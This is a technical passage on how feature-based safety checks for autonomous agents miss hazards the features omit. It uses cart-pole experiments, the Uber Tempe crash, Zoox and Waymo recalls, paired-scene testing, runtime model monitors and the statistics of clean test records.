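Removing any one of the conditions changes the outcome. If x₂ also influences x₁, a program can estimate x₂ from how x₁ moves, although a weak influence makes the estimate very sensitive to noise. If x₂ settles by itself, it stays within a range that a finite margin can cover, though that margin may be large. In one of Mootz and colleagues' examples, the hidden quantity was stable but settled so slowly that the system became unsafe while the check's reading stayed at a safe-looking 0.5.

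The third condition is easy to overlook. Mootz and colleagues replace ℓx₂ with ℓ·tanh(x₂), which never exceeds ℓ. x₂ is still hidden and grows without limit, but the harm it can cause is limited, so subtracting ℓ from the check's value restores the guarantee.

For linear systems, a designer can test before training whether the features omit something that makes a certificate impossible. Under some technical conditions, a finite margin is enough if no hidden quantity that grows affects h, and no certificate exists otherwise. The test requires the system's equations, which most people who use a learned encoder don't have.

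### Two carts that look identical to the check

The cart and pole provide a physical example. The cart runs without friction on a track that ends two metres either side of the centre, and safety means staying on the track. Suppose the check and the controller read only the angle of the pole and how fast it is turning, which are the natural features for balancing it. If the pole is exactly upright and the cart is rolling at a constant speed, both features stay at zero until the cart runs off the end.

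Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs that both began with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre. In the other, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. At every moment, the check's inputs and the prediction errors were the same in both runs. The first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second left it at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. A coasting cart doesn't speed up by itself, so the hidden motion is less unstable than in the proof, but it still takes the cart arbitrarily far.

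A designer who leaves the cart's position off a list can at least notice the omission by reading the list. To test whether the defect could reveal the same problem in a learned encoder, Mootz and colleagues trained 60 encoders to compress four numbers, the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, into a two-number latent. Thirty learned only to predict how the latent would move and to imitate a good controller. The other thirty also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent. With this extra task, the typical error in the recovered position fell from 14 centimetres to 6 millimetres, and imitation was no worse.

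The latent model's error did not reflect this improvement. It averaged 1.29 for the encoders that kept the position and 0.96 for the others, and the two ranges overlapped. The estimated defect separated the groups completely, with a median of 0.032 for the encoders that kept the position and 0.803 for the others. Because h falls from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at either end, a defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 metres of uncertainty about the cart's position.

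The researchers then asked whether the margins left any part of the track where the check could guarantee safety. Some part remained for 29 of the 30 encoders that had learned to keep the position, and for none of the 29 others that they could evaluate. The count for the first group depends on α, which the designer chooses, and rose from 3 at the most cautious setting they tried to 30 at the least cautious. The count for the other group was zero at every setting.

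These counts describe only what the theory could guarantee. In the test runs, the cart stayed on the track every time in 59 of the 60 cases. The exception, which the researchers left out of the 29, was an encoder without the extra task. In one of its runs, the cart reached the end of the track while the check still gave a positive value of 0.26.

The experiment is also much easier than the problem that motivated it. The encoders received the exact physical state instead of camera images, and learned from a controller that had access to all of that state. Mootz and colleagues estimated the defect from sampled runs. The estimate can be too high or too low, so they offer it as a diagnosis rather than a certificate. They also didn't build a working safety filter from these encoders. The impossibility proof assumes that a quantity is perfectly hidden, but a real encoder may let a trace of it through.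 How strong that trace must be for a monitor to use it, given noise and limited time, is an open question.

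## Finding safety-relevant details that the features omit

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Like a feature-based safety check, the car's software turned sensor data into labels, positions and speeds, and used these to judge whether anything was in the way.

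### The Tempe crash

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software then had to predict where she would go from her past positions and a typical goal for objects with the same label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software ignored the positions it had recorded under the old one. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

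| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
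| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road all this time, but the software discarded the evidence of her movement each time it gave her a new label. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and, within the software's own limits on braking, needed about 42 metres to stop. At that speed it covered 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. This left about 3.5 seconds in which a correct prediction would have let the car stop in time. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer stop.

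The design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", NTSB investigators wrote in a passage that Fortune (2019) quoted. The software assigned a goal only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman as one.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, because the operator was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. With those positions, the software might have predicted the crossing even while misclassifying the woman as a bicycle.

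### Two recalls with a stated cause

Companies that recall vehicles in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Many of these reports leave the cause blank, but two from the robotaxi company Zoox state it.

On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter rode into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that, at speeds below 0.5 m/s, the vehicle might not detect a person lying in certain places right next to it, so it could lose track of someone it had already detected and drive off. As in Tempe, the software's latest reading replaced earlier information that still mattered. A rule that treated a person who disappeared beside the vehicle as still there would have kept it stationary.

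A month earlier, a Zoox robotaxi had collided with a car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 miles per hour, the robotaxi could predict with too much confidence that the car would keep going, plan its path on that basis, and recognize too late that the car had stopped. The robotaxi had detected the car, but its plan didn't allow for the possibility that the car would stop.

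### Kinds of omission

It is hard to search for "anything we forgot", so it helps to divide omissions into kinds and look for each one separately:

| What is missing | Example | Question for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of object | Land mines in Road Runner | What else could cause this harm? |
| A property | Whether the warehouse floor is wet | What could make the same action more dangerous? |
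| Something in the past | The fallen scooter rider | What could have happened earlier that still matters now? |
| Another agent's behaviour | A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | What else could this person or vehicle do next? |

A recent crash shows why the past needs its own row. In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced a recall over junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that the car stopped at the officer's signal, lost sight of the officer, and moved forward into another vehicle. Neither account explains what the software did with the signal, but a check would need information about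 earlier signals, because a camera image of an apparently clear junction looks the same whether or not an officer gave a stop signal five seconds ago.

An accident can happen even when the features include the relevant hazard. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected the water and slowed down, but didn't stop. The fault was in the response, so adding a flood detector would not have helped. In other cases, the cause is unclear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo cars and chains, gates or similar barriers, and attributes them either to how the software detected the objects or to how it responded. To find out which, an engineer needs a log of the features that the software extracted just before each collision.

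### Reviewing the harms against the feature list

The easiest test requires no software. A reviewer lists what each harm depends on, as the designer should have done, and marks each item as a feature, a constant or an assumption. Any unmarked item is an omission. Each assumption, such as "the floor is dry", needs a justification.

This works best if the list of harms comes from several sources. Accident records would not have helped in Tempe, where they listed no injured pedestrians on that stretch of road in ten years. The designers would have learned more by visiting the site. A brick strip in the central reservation looked like a footpath and led towards the road, and four signs told pedestrians not to cross, which suggests that some had tried. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 150 metres of the road, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

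A review can find a missing feature before anyone has built the check, but it can't show whether the features on the list work. It also depends on a reviewer thinking of the harm, so it helps to include people who work where the agent will operate. A warehouse cleaner, for example, knows when the floors are wet and may know that forklift drivers take a shortcut through the loading bay.

### Testing with paired scenes

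A more direct test uses two scenes that are identical except for one detail, chosen so that the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. Mootz and colleagues' maze scenes, which differed only in the position of a block, are an example. An engineer can apply the method to any check in five steps:

1. Choose a detail from the review, such as the wet floor.
2. Find a situation in which this detail decides whether an action is safe. For the warehouse robot, this could be driving on at 3 m/s with 2.4 metres to go.
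3. Confirm that the action really is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other, using a simulator or a controlled trial with a dummy shelf.
4. Give both scenes to the feature extractor and record the features and the check's answers.
5. Repeat this with different distances, speeds, lighting and backgrounds.

There are four possible results:

| Answer in the safe scene | Answer in the hazardous scene | Interpretation |
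|---|---|---|
| Allow | Refuse | The check distinguishes the scenes |
| Refuse | Refuse | No miss, but the check refuses a safe action |
| Allow | Allow | A miss |
| Refuse | Allow | A miss and a needless refusal, probably because of noise or an irrelevant detail |

If the check gives the same answer for both scenes, the recorded features help to explain why. If the features are the same, either the extractor lost the detail or the sensors never recorded it, and comparing the two raw images may show which. If the features differ, the information reached the check, and the fault is in the rule or its threshold.

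Pairs of scenes can test for every kind of omission. For an omitted object, the engineer includes it in one scene and leaves it out of the other. For an omitted past event, both scenes end with the same image but begin differently, for example with and without an officer's stop signal. For another agent's behaviour, both scenes begin the same way, but a car in a driveway stops in one and pulls out in the other. Which one will happen can't be known in advance, so the check should allow only actions that are safe either way.

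In a real building it is hard to change only one thing. Mopping the floor may also change the reflections and shift the robot's starting position by a few centimetres. The engineer should include some pairs of scenes in which nothing is deliberately changed. If the check often gives different answers for the two scenes in such a pair, a different answer for a wet and a dry floor is only weak evidence that the water made the difference.

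If the engineer has ruled out noise, a single pair can prove that the features omit a safety-relevant detail. Pairs test only the details somebody chose to vary, so other omissions may remain however many pairs succeed.

### Counting harm without using the extracted features

Suppose a shield for Road Runner records a violation whenever the extracted positions show the bird too close to the coyote or the car. If the bird dies by stepping on a mine, the shield records no violation, but the game's life counter records the death. Counting violations with the shield's own features can test whether the shield follows its rule, but not whether the rule prevents harm.

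The count should therefore come from something that doesn't depend on the extractor. In a simulator, this can be the full state or the game's record of losses. On a robot, it can be a bumper switch, a separate sensor, or people watching recordings. Zoox's vehicles, for example, have an impact detection system that is separate from the software that tracks people. When the system detects an impact, it alerts staff, who then take a closer look.

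Comparing the independent count with the check's own record helps identify the cause of a harm. If the check allowed the harmful action, an engineer can work out the correct feature values by hand from the recording and rerun the check with them. If the check now rejects the action, the extractor made an error. If it still allows the action, either a feature is missing or the rule or dynamics model is wrong. If harm occurred even though the check rejected the action, the backup policy needs attention.

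Serious harm is rare, so it is useful to count near misses too, such as hard braking or a person stepping out of the way. The definition of a near miss must not rely on the features being tested. For example, "less than a metre from a detected obstacle" would miss the same obstacles as the safety check, because it leaves out any that the detector does not report.

Outside observers may also notice a pattern. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations for this behaviour. Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. They were counting how often a car passed a bus with its stop arm out, which they could do without knowing in advance which part of the software was responsible.

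### Learning where the errors cluster

A program can learn where an agent tends to go wrong if people can watch the agent or show it what to do. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method for agents trained in a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world. For example, if the simulator has no ambulances, the trained agent can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from a road without one, so it keeps driving instead of pulling over.

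They define a *blind spot* as a situation, as the agent perceives it, in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same. If s is what the agent perceives, r is a real situation, and π(s) is the agent's action, then

s is a blind spot if there is an r that looks like s in which π(s) is unacceptable.

One report of an unacceptable action is therefore enough to mark s as a blind spot, but even a hundred reports that the action was fine don't rule one out, because the ambulance may not have appeared yet.

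The reports can come from *corrections*, where a person watches the agent and steps in when it makes a mistake, or from *demonstrations*, where the person performs the task and the program records each point where the agent would have acted differently. Demonstrations are usually easier to collect, but a different action isn't necessarily a wrong one. The program estimates how reliable the reports are, combines the reports for each situation, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in situations without reports. When the classifier predicts a blind spot, the agent asks a person what to do.

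Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple games with simulated people. In a version of FlappyBird, a bird has to fly between pipes. It should fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but the agent has no feature for the material. The table shows the results when the simulated person objected only to costly mistakes:

| Method | Reward | How often the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
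| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, every difference counts as an error | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, a person reviews the differences | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent recovered more than half of the reward it lost by never asking, and it asked at only one step in seven. Reviewing the demonstrations made the result worse than never asking, even though it should have made the reports more accurate. An expert flies low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations show little about what happens to a bird that flies high. At the start of the approach, the reviewer judged the agent's action acceptable even though it differed from the expert's, so the agent didn't ask for help and flew on into situations that no demonstration covered.

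Recordings of skilled drivers are less useful for finding omissions because skilled drivers avoid the situations in which a bad check would fail. Recordings of the agent itself, with a safety driver who intervenes, are more informative if the driver is paying attention, unlike the operator in Tempe.

The method also works only if blind spots are related to features the agent has. In the other game, the agent catches falling fruit and has no feature that distinguishes good fruit from bad. Bad fruit falls only on the right-hand side of the screen, so the classifier can learn to predict blind spots there. If bad fruit could fall anywhere, the classifier couldn't narrow down where the danger is. Even accurate predictions of blind spots show only where the agent goes wrong, so an engineer still has to look at the recordings from those places and work out what the features are missing.

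A builder who wants to keep a readable rule instead of training a latent safety filter can use such a map to look for the feature to add.

### Comparing predictions with observations

After testing ends and the agent is in use, an engineer can keep looking for omissions with a *model monitor*. The monitor uses the dynamics model to predict the next features and compares them with the ones the extractor returns. Fulton and colleagues recommend this continual check.

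For the car at the stop sign, suppose the features are x and v and the car accelerates at a for a time t. The monitor raises an alarm unless the new readings x′ and v′ satisfy

|x′ − (x + vt + at²/2)| ≤ e₁ and |v′ − (v + at)| ≤ e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ allow for measurement errors. If these limits are too tight, the monitor produces constant false alarms. If they are too loose, it overlooks real changes.

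The warehouse robot's model assumes a dry floor, on which the robot brakes at 5 m/s². After braking from 3 m/s for a tenth of a second, the robot should be moving at 2.5 m/s, but on a wet floor it is still moving at 2.8 m/s. The monitor detects this 0.3 m/s difference at once if the combined error in the two speed readings is at most 0.1 m/s.

But this comes too late, because the dry-floor rule lets the robot get to 0.9 metres from the shelf before it brakes. On a wet floor it needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it hits the shelf at about 2.3 m/s. Before it brakes, the monitor has nothing to detect, because a robot rolling at a constant speed moves the same way on both floors. The robot could instead test its brakes briefly while it is still more than 2.25 metres away, and keep braking if the floor is wet. This works only if the floor ahead is no more slippery than the floor under the wheels.

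In Tempe, the software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay still or travel along the next lane, while she was walking across the road. A monitor that compared her positions with these predictions would probably have found mismatches seconds before the impact, and might have given a useful warning. But it would have had to keep treating her as the same object each time the software changed her label, which the software's own predictions did not do.

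Several kinds of omission produce no mismatch in time:

- A property has no effect until the agent does something that depends on it, like the wet floor before the robot brakes.
- An object doesn't affect the features until the harm occurs. In Road Runner, the bird, the car and the coyote all move as predicted until the bird steps on a mine.
- A detail changes how bad the outcome is without changing any movement. A robot pushing a box feels the same resistance whether the box contains books or, at the same weight, glassware.
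- A hidden quantity never influences the features at all, in which case, as Mootz and colleagues proved, no monitor that reads only the features and actions can detect it.

### Responding to a mismatch

When the monitor raises an alarm, the agent usually switches to the backup policy, which may depend on the assumption that has just failed. For example, if the monitor detects weaker brakes than expected, braking at the last moment is no longer safe. The designer should therefore test the backup policy under the conditions that trigger the alarm, and have the agent keep a larger distance than the model requires.

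Handing control to a person takes time. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over and partly because Uber was worried about false alarms. The software gave no warning when the delay began, and in Tempe the delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. A designer who relies on a person has to account for that person's reaction time when calculating the safe distance, just as the stop-sign inequality accounts for the time between decisions.

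Another response is to repair the model. Fulton and colleagues describe earlier work by Fulton and André Platzer in which the system tries to minimize the gap between prediction and observation, so the agent tends to return to situations where the model is accurate. This seemed to work well when the errors were small and occasional, but Fulton and colleagues consider it unprincipled. They prefer a system that works out why its prediction was wrong, corrects the model, and derives a new constraint with a new proof. Their exploratory FOSSIL+ system is a step toward this.

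A repair can change only what the model already contains. After braking on a wet floor, the warehouse robot can lower its estimate of the braking rate from 5 to 2 m/s², but it can't add a feature for wet floors unless a sensor or other source of information lets it recognise one in advance. If it keeps adjusting the estimate as it moves between wet and dry aisles, the adjustments may also hide the missing feature from the engineers. Logging the time and place of every repair would let them notice that the low estimates all come from freshly mopped aisles.

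### What a clean test record supports

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test episodes without a violation. If the episodes are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. Engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. For n episodes, the limit is approximately 3/n.

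A violation rate of 0.1 per cent per episode may still be too high. At that rate, a fleet that completes 1,000 episodes a day would average one violation a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million episodes without a violation.

The episodes must also be independent. If the engineers run each of 30 scenes 100 times, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scene, they have only about 30 independent cases, and the limit is close to 10 per cent.

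The mix of conditions matters even more for omitted features. Suppose the floor was wet in 30 of the 3,000 episodes, or 1 per cent, and all 30 were clean. Those episodes show only that the rate on wet floors is below about 10 per cent. In a warehouse where half the floors are wet, the overall rate could be nearly 5 per cent, about fifty times the limit suggested by the full record. If no floor was wet during testing, the record provides no limit for wet floors.

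Engineers can also get a clean record by repeating the test until a run has no violations by chance. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1 per cent of episodes, and after each violation they make a change that has no effect and start a new run of 3,000 episodes. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of being clean, so after 14 runs they have probably had at least one clean run. A reviewer therefore needs to know about the abandoned runs as well as the successful one.

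Evidence from earlier driving may not apply after the software changes. Waymo's cars had long had a function that kept them from blocking buses. The school-bus problem appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then wrongly concluded that they were blocking a bus and drove on. The years of driving before that release provided no evidence about how the function would work with the new predictions. Fulton and colleagues argue that a purely statistical case for safety is impractical partly because even a slight modification should require gathering the evidence again.

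A repair also needs its own test record. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix in November 2025. A year later, according to The Straits Times, NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Incidents also continued after Waymo's construction-zone recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when cars drove into closed freeway areas, and says a software update had reached the whole fleet by the end of June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo has since stopped using freeways while it works on another remedy.

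### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask the check's builder the questions below. If the builder has no evidence for an answer, the safety case rests on an assumption, and the builder should say so.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the list of harms come from? | Incident records, site visits and interviews with people who work there | The list matches what the detector already recognised |
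| What does each harm depend on? | A feature, constant or stated assumption for every quantity | Constants measured in only one set of conditions |
| Can the check distinguish a hazard from a similar safe situation? | Paired scenes for objects, properties, past events and behaviour, with the features recorded | Only objects were varied |
| Who or what counted the violations? | A sensor, simulator state or human reviewer independent of the extractor | The count uses the check's own features |
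| Where do failures and interventions cluster? | Recordings of the agent itself, grouped by place and situation | Only recordings of expert drivers |
| What happens when a prediction is wrong? | Alarm logs, response times and tests of the backup policy under the same conditions | The backup policy relies on the assumption that failed |
| Which omissions would the monitor not detect? | A list, with another safeguard for each | The builder claims that there are none |
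| What does the test record cover? | The number of independent episodes in each condition, the software version and all abandoned runs | One total for all conditions |
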